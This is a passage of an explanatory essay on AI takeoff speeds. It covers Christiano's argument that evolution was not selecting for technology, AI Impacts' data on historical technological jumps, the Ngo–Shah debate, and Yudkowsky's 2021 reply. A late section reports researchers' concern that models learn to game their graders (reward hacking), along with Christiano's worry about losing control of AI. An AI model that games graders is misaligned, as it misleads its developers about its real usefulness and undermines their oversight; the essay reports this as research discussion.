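This is surprisingly close to what Yudkowsky inferred about hominins. A better algorithm made extra hardware more valuable, so developers bought far more of it, and the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. This seems to support his inference from brain size, but it seems to weaken his expectation that software matters far more than hardware, along with the idea that an AI could make enormous gains by rewriting its code on the computers it already has. If the best new algorithms are better only in larger training runs, an AI would have to wait for those runs. He did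 allow that an existing design might take off just from being given vastly more computing power, but he saw no way to estimate the odds.

Better algorithms still greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that this compute requirement halves every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the halving time at two months, though the result depends partly on how the author chose to weight each level of ability. These figures describe how fast others can catch up with a level that some model has already reached, which may be much easier than getting there first. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold, and that better training data may account for most of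 what people call algorithmic progress.

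## Christiano's 2018 reply: evolution was not selecting for technology

Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that natural selection may have acted much more strongly on human brains than on chimpanzee brains. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) based his reply to the chimpanzee argument on a similar point. He argued that evolution had hardly been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so their lack of it is poor evidence about how suddenly AI will improve.

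Christiano's general case for a smooth takeoff is that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the full one, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would change the world almost as much. He considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument against this. If the slightly worse version were like a chimpanzee, it would be close to useless, and the first good version would arrive with little warning. He therefore needed to explain the human leap without implying that AI's precursors would be useless too.

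### What evolution was rewarding

A chimpanzee leaves more offspring by finding food, avoiding leopards and managing its relations with other chimpanzees. These tasks overlap a little with the abilities behind science and technology, and Christiano thinks this overlap is the only reason evolution eventually produced humans. But a talent for metallurgy would not have helped an ape living where no one worked metal. Christiano thinks humans are still clearly better than chimpanzees at the tasks evolution did select chimpanzees for, but by a much less striking margin. He suggests comparing this margin with the gap between chimpanzees and gibbons, or between lemurs and squirrels.

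The research group AI Impacts published a similar argument on the same day. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced the group's list of reasons to expect a jump and remarked that Christiano had had "basically the same idea at the same time". In the list, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts describes evolution as selecting for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. By that standard, it isn't clear that humans outdid earlier hominins by more than those hominins had outdone other animals. Hanson's estimate of four million people at the start of farming fits this view, since that isn't an extraordinary number for a widespread mammal.

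The traits that evolution selects for also change over time. Once some of our ancestors lived in groups whose members copied one another's tools, being slightly better at copying could become an advantage, and a trait that had gone unselected for millions of years could improve quickly. Richard Ngo, who quotes Christiano's argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), looked for other sudden changes in biology and mentions runaway sexual selection, the process often used to explain the peacock's tail. He thinks the objective changed in such cases, and that the animals didn't suddenly become much fitter in a fixed environment.

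Christiano expects nothing like this to happen to AI. Developers want useful systems at every stage, so usefulness should rise smoothly. He wrote that progress in usefulness was likely to be "linear", though he also expects it to speed up eventually. He accepted that abrupt shifts often happen within a single training run, when training starts to reward a skill it previously did not, but denied that they happen to the field of machine learning as a whole.

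One could object that evolution was always selecting for fitness, and that technology has made humans enormously fit, so evolution was selecting for the right thing all along and just took a long time to succeed. Christiano replies that evolution is limited in two ways. The first is that it can't select for a skill because it will help an animal's distant descendants.

The second is that selection acts on individuals, while most of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Suppose someone in a band of 30 invents a better spear and teaches everyone to make it, and all 30 then raise 10% more children. The band does well, but the inventor's genes become no more common within it. Christiano concludes that evolution "really is optimizing something quite different" from human domination of the world. He probably overstates this when he writes that individuals barely benefit from passing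 on knowledge, because parents who teach their own children help their own genes spread.

Christiano concedes to Yudkowsky that a small change in a brain could bring a huge gain in power. He writes that we shouldn't be surprised if simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. But he argues that evolution could go millions of years without making such a change because it brought apes no immediate advantage, whereas AI developers would make it as soon as they could. His argument depends on how much developers overlook, which Ngo and another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, later disputed.

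The archaeological record partly fits the reply. If toolmaking and social learning began to matter to hominins at some point, steady improvement should have followed, and brains and stone tools did improve over hundreds of thousands of years. But the steepest part of the human rise came after farming began, when brains had stopped growing. A change in what selection favored can explain that part only by having earlier produced people who could accumulate knowledge.

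### A toy example

Some invented numbers help illustrate the reply. Suppose an optimizing process gives a creature ten points of skill each round, divided between survival and technology according to the weight it places on each. In the first case, loosely modelled on evolution, technology has a weight of 1% for 90 rounds and then 90% for ten rounds. In the second, loosely modelled on AI development, technology has a weight of 90% throughout.

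| Round | Technological skill, weight rises late | Survival skill, weight rises late | Technological skill, constant high weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 297 | 270 |
| 60 | 6 | 594 | 540 |
| 90 | 9 | 891 | 810 |
| 95 | 54 | 896 | 855 |
| 100 | 99 | 901 | 900 |

Technological ability has no threshold here, since a point of effort always adds a point of skill. Someone who saw only the first column of skills might infer one, because ability grows slowly for 90 rounds and then multiplies elevenfold in ten. The score, calculated with the weights in force at the time, rises at a similar rate before and after the change, by about 9.8 and 8.2 points a round. This is what Christiano means when he says that evolution changes continuously on the narrow measure it is optimizing but can change extremely fast on others.

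The process with a constant weight also reaches 99 points of technological skill sooner, in 11 rounds, while the other process needs 100. Christiano's reply therefore gives a reason to expect AI to be useful early, but no reason to expect it to improve slowly.

The example is smooth because it assumes that skill is smooth. If a creature's usefulness instead equaled its technological skill up to 50 points, and ten times its skill above that, progress would not be smooth even with the constant weight. Skill would go from 45 in the fifth round to 54 in the sixth, and usefulness would jump from 45 to 540. Aiming at technology from the start would make the jump come earlier but not make it gentler. So although a late change of target is enough to produce a leap like ours, keeping the target constant doesn't guarantee smooth progress, and Christiano's argument also depends on sharp thresholds being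 rare.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues against Christiano's reply that a process aimed at intelligence should produce sudden jumps in intelligence more often than a process aimed at something else, since evolution and gradient descent both move in whichever nearby direction brings the most improvement. A commenter answered that evolution had no consistent direction until recently. If it began to select for general intelligence only with the hominins, progress since then could have been continuous, though fast by evolutionary standards. The commenter therefore thought evolution was poor evidence for or against discontinuity.

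According to the same post, developers probably won't aim at intelligence directly, because so far they have mostly used narrow substitutes that are easier to measure. This is true of individual training runs. But developers also keep or abandon whole methods based on how useful the results are, and Christiano's claim is about progress at that level.

### Why generality should come early

Christiano's essay also discusses the possibility that a mind could be universal, meaning that it could reach any level of ability by learning on its own, given enough time. If chimpanzees fall just short of this threshold and humans just pass it, an AI might become vastly more powerful on crossing it.

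Christiano expects AI to become a general learner while it is still weak. If generality is useful, developers will build it into weak systems as soon as the gain in usefulness outweighs the drawbacks. If it isn't useful, AI can become powerful without it. He thought researchers in 2018 could already have built a general learner but hadn't because it would have been extremely slow and no better at the tasks they cared about. The first general learner would then be a bad one, which later work would gradually improve.

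In an interview with 80,000 Hours released in October 2018, Christiano imagined a mind only as clever as a crow but designed for science and engineering. He found it quite conceivable that such a mind would far outperform humans at both. He also thought that the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and that anyone who had it in 2018 would almost certainly have gained a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. His gradualism depends on AI becoming powerful well before it matches people at everything.

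The weak point is the assumption that developers know how to trade speed for generality. An online reading group objected that nobody can make this trade without knowing what produces generality. Christiano's claim about 2018 is also hard to check, because he said his reasons were too complicated to include. He added that his case didn't depend on the claim.

### A limit on what the human case can prove

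Christiano thought his explanation was simpler than the alternative, which is that intelligence is unlike other technologies. We already know that evolution and engineers optimize for different things, and that may be enough to explain why the human leap looks unlike the normal development of technology. He argued that how likely his explanation was beforehand limits how far the leap should change anyone's mind about intelligence.

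This follows from Bayes' rule. Call intelligence "lumpy" if small changes in the design of a mind sometimes bring enormous gains. Then

odds of lumpy after seeing the leap = odds before × P(leap if lumpy) ÷ P(leap if not lumpy).

The first probability is at most 1. If Christiano's story has probability p of being true, and would have produced the leap without any lumpiness, the second is at least p. The leap can therefore multiply the odds by at most 1/p.

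The more plausible Christiano's story was beforehand, the less the leap supports the view that intelligence is lumpy. Someone who starts out 10% confident in that view has odds of 1 to 9. If Christiano's story had a prior probability of 50%, the leap can at most double those odds, giving 2 to 9, or 18%. If the story had a prior probability of 10%, the leap can multiply the odds by at most ten, giving 10 to 9, or 53%.

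The arithmetic is sound, but it is easy to use the wrong probability. Evolution almost certainly wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, but it is a much stronger claim that a change in selection would then produce a leap as large as ours in a world where intelligence isn't lumpy. Suppose the change in selection had a 50% chance of happening but would have led to so large a leap only one time in five. The probability of both is 10%, which brings the limit back up from two to ten. Christiano also already knew about the leap when he thought of his explanation, which makes the explanation's prior probability easy to overestimate.

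The limit applies only to how much someone's view changes. A person who began at 50%, perhaps because of the arguments about self-improving AI, could still end up at 67% with the more generous prior for Christiano's story. To persuade people to start with a low probability, Christiano needs evidence that technologies rarely advance in sudden jumps.

### How often ordinary technologies jump

In 2018 Christiano wrote that his basic argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The most thorough check of that record is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020). The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, found historical data on relevant measures, and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year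 and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to a century or more. Many of the jumps were measured against sparse or erratic data. The researchers judged that 14 of the century-sized jumps clearly broke with the earlier trend, and traced them to ten events.

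| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
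| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
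| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |

Several of these jumps happened on measures that nobody was mainly trying to improve, as Christiano would expect. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the earlier record was about one mile, because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Even nuclear weapons, the largest jump in explosive power per unit of weight, weren't clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion.

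The statistics also support this. The study separated the features of products, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to a technology's purpose or overall value. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. But the study didn't measure how hard people were trying to advance each trend. Grace lists whether more direct effort makes progress smoother as an open question, and it is the most important one for Christiano's argument.

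Two of the jumps show how steady progress can produce a sudden result. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further for years, but their speed had no effect on the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean in 1903 at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. When an aeroplane finally made the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Long-range missiles made a similar jump, since a rocket has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. AI's usefulness could jump in the same way if, for example, AI had to be highly reliable before anyone could leave it to work alone. Grace points out that someone watching the progress of rockets could have forecast the missile jump, so a jump caused by a threshold doesn't have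 to come as a surprise.

On average, each trend had about one clear, century-sized jump per thousand years, or a 2% chance of one in any 20 years. Such jumps still accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the study. These figures are rough upper limits, because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate survey of 50 technologies that found 12 apparently big jumps. It gives a rough guess that about four would hold up under closer study, and says even that might be too many.

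The evidence for smooth progress was weaker in 2020 than it had seemed when Christiano wrote. In 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and it called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low". By 2020, it had found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends it studied, and Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought. The jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. After the 1987 jump in superconductor temperature, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

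The study's two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, helping to start the present wave of AI. Neither had a jump of ten years. But measuring jumps in years sets a very high bar for a field that moves this fast. GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2, so at a steady rate of progress, a company that had gone straight from one to the other would have made a jump of only about four years, which AI Impacts wouldn't have counted as even a moderate one.

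### Reactions from 2018 to 2020

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018) reproduces Yudkowsky's initial remarks on the AI Impacts version. He thought it raised the level of the debate by a lot, but didn't see why evolution's indifference to science and engineering answered the observation that hominins got better at them so quickly. He could imagine one detailed argument that might be behind it, but wasn't sure it was the intended one. In 2021 he gave his full answer, which is that one small change can open many domains at once.

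In the same post, Soares objected to the word "discontinuity". He thought AIs able to rewrite themselves probably would gain intelligence in leaps, but he didn't consider this the central disagreement. He cared more about whether early progress would come from improving existing systems or from new ones. He expected different teams to build different designs, some of which would improve far more steeply than anything before them. He thought a new system might sometimes surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon. His example was DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, a restructured design that learned much faster than its predecessor, AlphaGo. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she meant one system doing much better than the previous one. The AI Soares describes would count, so changing the word doesn't remove the disagreement.

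Another reader asked Christiano whether his reply also covered differences among people, such as the gap in technical ability between von Neumann and an average person with a brain of similar size. Christiano thought it did, but less strongly, because evolution had come closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. He then compared this with running. An exceptional runner in one half-marathon was about 50% faster than a typical one, so he looked up how long engineers had taken to raise the land speed record by 50% each time. It had taken around eight years, much less than he expected. He admitted that this seemed to undermine his point and that the analogy no longer looked very good to him.

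The essay persuaded many readers, some of whom found the passage on chimpanzees the most convincing part. At least one became less convinced of Christiano's view, having expected a stronger case from him. In April 2019 another reader complained that 14 months had passed without a convincing rebuttal from an established researcher. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, offered some tentative reasons for doubt. One was that AI companies don't release a new system every day. If ability rises steeply enough, a system two months ahead of its rivals could have an overwhelming lead even though the underlying progress is continuous. This is compatible with everything Christiano's reply says about selection.

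Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, credited the essay in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* with shifting views among people concerned about AI risk. He saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. Ngo, in a comment on *Responses to Christiano on takeoff speeds*, called the argument "possibly disproportionately influential, given its brevity" and said he found it only moderately persuasive. He then wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which named it the changing selection pressures argument and moved him slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He also thought that settling the matter would make little difference to safety work, because Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

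## Whether AI developers would overlook less than evolution did

Christiano's reply works only if the human leap happened because evolution did not select for culture and technology for most of its history, and if AI developers won't overlook anything comparable. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo turned these conditions into two questions and gave a rough probability for each.

- The chimpanzee question: could simple changes make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture? Ngo put 50% on yes.
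- The developer question: will people keep pursuing every simple change that would make their AI systems much more powerful? Ngo put 30% on yes.

He asked about culture instead of technology or science because almost all intellectual work builds on what other people know, and because primitive culture is easier to picture than primitive science. He found it very hard to make either question precise, and readers soon disagreed about what a "yes" would mean.

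### Why other animals lack advanced culture

Ngo divides the skills behind human intelligence into general cognitive skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as recognising faces and emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good cognitive and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. Even parrots, which can pronounce words, have no simple language of their own. He considers three explanations for this and guesses how likely each is to be the most important.

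| Explanation | Probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Not useful:** advanced culture does little for a species with weaker cognitive and social skills | 40% | Some abilities may suddenly become valuable once others are good enough |
| **Not selected for:** culture would help, but evolution doesn't directly reward it | 45% | The leap came from evolution's selection target, as Christiano argues |
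| **Too complex:** such a species can't acquire advanced culture | 15% | AI may pick up important skills quickly once it has the prerequisites |

The explanation "not selected for" fits Christiano's reply best. Culture takes several participants, so an ape that starts using words gains nothing if no other ape understands them. Even when listeners understand, the speaker may deceive them, or they may take useful information and give nothing back. Ngo doubts that these obstacles are big enough to explain everything, because many altruistic behaviours have overcome them, perhaps by starting among relatives, as the biologist Kevin Laland has suggested language did. If chimpanzees evolved to help one another, and simple culture would have been even more useful, it is odd that they didn't evolve it. Ngo still gives "not selected for" the highest probability, because he finds it plausible that a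 few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

He found "too complex" the hardest to judge. Human infants have a very sophisticated ability to learn language, which may depend on general abilities that took a long time to evolve. But grammar may simply reflect ways of thinking that our ancestors already had.

### The copying calculation

Ngo's main reason for "not useful" is that copying errors destroy culture. Suppose a skill passes down a chain of learners, each of whom copies it correctly with probability p. The chain always has a first person, a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, so the expected number of people who ever know the skill is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p).

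| Chance of copying correctly | Expected length of the chain | Chance of copying all ten steps of a technique, if each step has this chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 people | 11% |
| 90% | 10 people | 35% |
| 95% | 20 people | 60% |
| 99% | 100 people | 90% |

Halving the error rate, for example by going from 90% to 95%, doubles the length. This is the same sum as in Yudkowsky's model of a self-improving AI, with p in place of k. The sum rises steeply as p approaches 100%, but it does so continuously. It applies only if each person teaches one other person. With two learners per person and a 90% success rate, each person passes the skill on to an average of 1.8 others, so on average it spreads.

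Ngo based the point on what he called experiments by Lewis and Laland, though their work was a computer simulation. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) models a group that starts with two simple skills. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents a basic skill from a list of ten, combines two skills it has, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to be lost. The rate of loss represents poor copying.

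Culture didn't accumulate when losses made up more than half of the steps, and groups sometimes had no culture at all. At exactly half, it could accumulate a little. At 40%, the number, complexity and usefulness of the skills increased sharply. On its own, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for the rate of combining skills. The rate at which groups invented basic skills made no significant difference.

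The threshold is at one half because every step either adds a skill or removes one. Over 5,000 steps, 40% losses mean about 3,000 gains and 2,000 losses, whereas with 60% losses the group forgets faster than it learns. A group just past the threshold, with 49% losses, would gain only about two skills per hundred steps, so if copying improved slowly, culture would start to build up slowly too. Loss was still the most important factor when Lewis and Laland varied each rate independently, so its importance doesn't come only from this arithmetic. But they note that nobody had measured how faithfully different species copy. The model therefore can't show where chimpanzees are relative to the threshold or how quickly our ancestors passed it.

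Laboratory work supports the general idea. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, researchers have had chains of volunteers pass on paper aeroplanes, handaxes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk, and in larger or partially connected groups. The finding about groups fits Ngo's other suggestion, based on Robin Dunbar's work, that our ancestors' brains grew to handle larger social groups and that culture may be more valuable in a bigger group. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that copying gets too much emphasis and that cumulative culture depends just as critically on flexible thinking.

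A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that some skills are much easier to teach than others, such as catching a fish compared with building a house. If each of ten skills becomes teachable at a different level of copying ability, each may appear suddenly, but the total rises one skill at a time as copying improves. *Culture without copying or selection* similarly treats fidelity as something that can depend on the content people are passing on. Ngo thought the objection was a good one, and answered that copying probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others. The ten-step column in the table illustrates why, since a modest improvement on each step raises the chance of getting the whole technique from 35% to 60%. The rise is then steeper, though still gradual.

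"Not useful" and "not selected for" may also both be true. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which species whose members already learn a lot from one another evolve large brains and more social learning under a wide range of conditions, provided that copying is more than 85% accurate. If nearly all individuals start out learning alone, copying has to be almost perfect. (The paper says these figures may be too high, because its assumptions are stacked against social learning.) Species that learn mostly alone have to cross a fitness valley, a stretch in which animals with a little of a new trait do worse than animals with none. Culture could therefore be very valuable to a species that has plenty of it, even though natural selection works against the first steps towards it. Engineers have an advantage here, because they can keep funding a method that is worse than its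 rivals for now if they expect it to do better later.

### What developers might miss

Christiano's reply also fails if developers, like evolution, take a long time to find some simple way to make AI much more useful. Ngo suspects that if we had never seen an example of cultural learning, we would not have predicted that it would make chimpanzees far fitter. He grants in a footnote that AI developers have humans as an example, but adds that this example hasn't taught us much about how or why our intelligence works.

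His historical case is neural networks, which he says AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. Neural networks didn't become the dominant approach until after AlexNet's success in 2012. The field neglected an important idea for decades, though for much of that time computers were too slow for large networks to do well. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's arrival didn't bring a jump in image recognition equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so the case is better evidence that researchers overlook important ideas than that finding them leads to sudden progress.

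Ngo expected Christiano to cite AI Impacts' finding that large jumps in technology are rare, and replied that machine learning isn't a typical technology. Training algorithms do most of the detailed design, and people contribute mainly at a high level. The effect of a new idea therefore depends on how much computing power is available when someone has it.

If ideas and computing power are substitutes, growth in computing power makes progress smoother. An idea that adds ten points takes a system from 10 to 20 if it comes early, but only from 1,000 to 1,010 if it comes late. If they are complements, a late idea has a bigger effect than an early one. The transformer seems to be an example, since its advantage over older networks grew with the scale of training. If researchers had found it later, when training runs were larger, the immediate gain would have been bigger.

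Ngo's best guess in 2020 was that AI had been in the substitutes regime when systems relied on domain-specific knowledge, and had probably moved towards complements as researchers turned to general methods. His worry is a version of the hardware overhang, which *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* credits to Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg. Because computing power can multiply the effect of an idea, Ngo would compare AI with fields where an essential resource was becoming exponentially cheaper, such as those relying on DNA sequencing. He gives no figures for how often progress jumps in such fields.

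He also thinks the opacity of neural networks makes oversights more likely. Developers don't understand most of a network's parameters, or what training is doing when it changes them, so their design ideas are only loosely connected to what makes the network work.

Even developers who know what they want may be unable to train for it. Ngo calls this capabilities misspecification, meaning that training produces abilities somewhat different from the intended ones, perhaps because good feedback or suitable training environments are hard to obtain. He thought developers might reach general intelligence by training on the most easily measured tasks that seem to require it and hoping that the skills transfer, as OpenAI did with its 2020 language model GPT-3. The AI's usefulness would then be partly a by-product of training, much as technology was a by-product of selection for fitness.

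One of Ngo's own footnotes contains a good argument on the other side. An AI can be valuable even if it is bad at large parts of a job, because people can supply the abilities it lacks. An animal has to do everything for itself. Lacking an ability may therefore only reduce an AI's value, even if the same lack would make an early hominin's other talents worthless.

### What a "yes" would mean

Ngo intended a "yes" to the chimpanzee question to support Christiano's position. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he explained that by a simple change he meant one that perhaps 100,000 years of medium-strength selection for culture could produce. If that much selection would have been enough, apes could have developed culture, and the leap came late because evolution wasn't selecting for it. A "no" would mean that culture is of little use to any species until it is close to human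 in other ways. The abruptness would then be a feature of intelligence itself, and AI developers might encounter it too.

Other readers took a "yes" to support a jump. If simple changes turned an ape into a species that accumulates culture, they reasoned, simple changes to a neural network might have an equally large effect. A "no" would count against a jump, because developers are unlikely to stumble on a complicated change. Shah thought the answer was obviously yes, since humans did evolve, unless an extraordinarily lucky mutation changed dozens of things at once.

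The two readings give very different results from the same probabilities. If the answers are independent, Ngo's figures give four cases.

| Chimpanzee question | Developer question | Probability | What follows on Ngo's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | Developers make the powerful changes early, while AI is weak, and progress is smooth |
| Yes | No | 35% | Developers find a powerful change late, and AI may jump |
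| No | Yes | 15% | Usefulness may rise abruptly however attentive developers are |
| No | No | 35% | Either cause could produce a jump |

One commenter noted that Christiano needs a "yes" to both, which leaves an 85% chance that he is wrong, and asked why Ngo had changed his mind so little. On the other reading, an AI jump like the human one requires that simple, powerful changes exist and that developers overlook them for a while, a combination with only a 35% chance.

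Ngo later said that the two questions are closely related, so multiplying their probabilities isn't safe. Depending on how they are related, the chance that at least one answer is "no" could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. The 85% is also only the chance that one reply to one argument fails, and AI could still progress smoothly for other reasons. Ngo gave a similar explanation for his small change of mind. He was answering a rebuttal of one piece of support for the claim that AI will improve itself very quickly, and by then he had lost some confidence that the argument was about the right thing.

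### Whether the selector has to be clever

Shah thought the developer question missed Christiano's point. In Shah's view, what a process selects for matters much more than how clever the selector is. Evolution selected for short-term reproductive success, and culture did little to improve that at first. People select for usefulness, and the equivalent of culture in an AI would be useful. Shah would expect continuous progress even if developers were as poor at optimizing as evolution, as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

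Shah gives the example of someone who spends years studying physics, then needs abstract algebra for research into general relativity. Because physics involves so much mathematics, this person learns algebra much faster than a typical beginner. Their ability in algebra jumps suddenly, while their ability in physics grows smoothly. Someone who had studied algebra first would have no such jump. It would be odd to call the late start in algebra an oversight, because the person was trying to learn physics. Shah says it would be similarly odd to call evolution's late start on culture an oversight.

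The example shows how a change of aim can produce a sudden gain, but it doesn't rule out sudden gains in AI. The physicist learns algebra quickly because of skills learned for another purpose. An AI might likewise improve abruptly at a task once developers start training it for that task, even if its overall usefulness rises smoothly. Shah conceded that the example overstates the case, since fitness connects evolution to culture more closely than a physicist is connected to algebra.

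Ngo replied that "evolution wasn't aiming at culture" and "evolution was bad at pursuing fitness" are roughly equivalent descriptions, because culture eventually helps fitness so much. Shah considered the second description unhelpful but not wrong, and added that if the comparison is about skill at long-term optimization, people are far better than evolution.

This disagreement about wording reflects a factual one. Shah asked whether a monkey with a mutation for slightly more culture would have more children. Ngo's position requires that such mutations would have this effect in many species, which Shah doubted. Models with a fitness valley support Shah's view, at least for species whose members learn mostly alone.

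Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys build one. He leaned slightly towards thinking that the monkeys' rise would be about as abrupt as ours. Shah expected it to be much smoother, so long as the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. The thought experiment makes their disagreement clearer than either of the original questions did.

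Shah also found it strange that Ngo expected more jumps from less capable developers, because deeper understanding makes fundamental insights possible, and these can themselves cause jumps, as with nuclear weapons. Ngo answered that he was thinking of developers who are clever enough to find powerful changes when they look in the right direction, but who may spend long periods looking in the wrong one while unused computing power builds up.

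### Training targets in 2025 and 2026

Shah said Ngo's conclusion would be much easier to believe if someone argued convincingly that people aren't selecting AI for intelligence. Several prominent researchers have since said that training targets differ from what users need, but none has claimed that people aren't selecting for intelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers want a new model to do well on evaluations at its release, so they ask what training would help with those tests (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He thought they did this inadvertently. If models are also poor at carrying skills over to new situations, he said, the combination could explain much of the gap between their test scores and their real-world performance. Patel liked the idea that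 the researchers were the real reward hackers, a term normally used for AI systems that find ways to score well without doing what their developers intended.

Other researchers had similar doubts. In *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics*, Palazzolo reported rising scepticism that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, could bring AI to the level of human experts in fields such as scientific research and healthcare.

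Christiano himself now worries about what training rewards. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) covers a Toronto lecture in which he warned that training favours high scores over real help and that models are learning to game the grading. The same month, he told Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. His main concern was losing control of AI, but a model that games its graders is also less useful than its scores suggest.

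All this supports a prediction Ngo made in 2020. He accepted Christiano's point that mismatched targets had not yet mattered for the field as a whole, but he expected them to become more of a problem as systems became more sophisticated.

The mismatch is still far smaller than evolution's. In the earlier toy example illustrating Christiano's reply, the weight on technology rose from 1% to 90%, which made technological skill grow 90 times as fast. If AI developers now put a weight of 60% on real usefulness, raising it to 90% would make progress only 1.5 times as fast. These weights are invented, but a test of coding or mathematics is surely much more relevant to useful work than an ape's reproductive success is to metallurgy.

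The models Sutskever described were also less useful than their scores implied, whereas a surprise leap would make models more useful than expected. This gap could still lead to a jump if the models already had most of the necessary knowledge and a new training method suddenly let them apply it. Otherwise, closing the gap would only make the models as useful as their scores implied.

Developers can also learn from users that a model disappoints and change how they train the next one, whereas evolution had no such feedback about apes' lack of technology. This correction works only while people can tell good work from work that merely scores well, so it becomes less reliable as AI takes on tasks that are harder to judge.

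## Yudkowsky's 2021 answer: one small change can open many domains

Yudkowsky typed his full reply to Christiano's 2018 essay into a chat channel as he read the essay on 14 September 2021, and the log appeared that November. He accepted that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees or humans useful, and that AI may become general along a somewhat different path because people are aiming at generality. He thought GPT-3 already showed this. It seemed to him less intelligent than a chimpanzee but able to handle a wide range of problems, because it had absorbed shallow patterns from an enormous amount of text.

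Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about why chimpanzees have no technology. Christiano says evolution never selected for making it, while Yudkowsky says chimpanzees' intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other fields. Our distant ancestors practised none of these, so no animal could have evolved a separate talent for each beforehand. People still built one, using brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other people.

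### What the human case reveals about possible minds

Natural selection adds genes slowly, and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees had only genes that had worked for apes. If engineering, mathematics and navigation had each needed their own new genes, humans could hardly have acquired all of those genes. Yudkowsky infers that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind gives it ability in many fields at once. He writes that there are places among the possible designs where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability".

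This inference doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. A farmer who strikes oil while digging a well learns that there is oil under the field, even though he wasn't looking for it. Christiano's reply may explain why evolution took so long to reach a general mind, but such a mind was still possible to reach.

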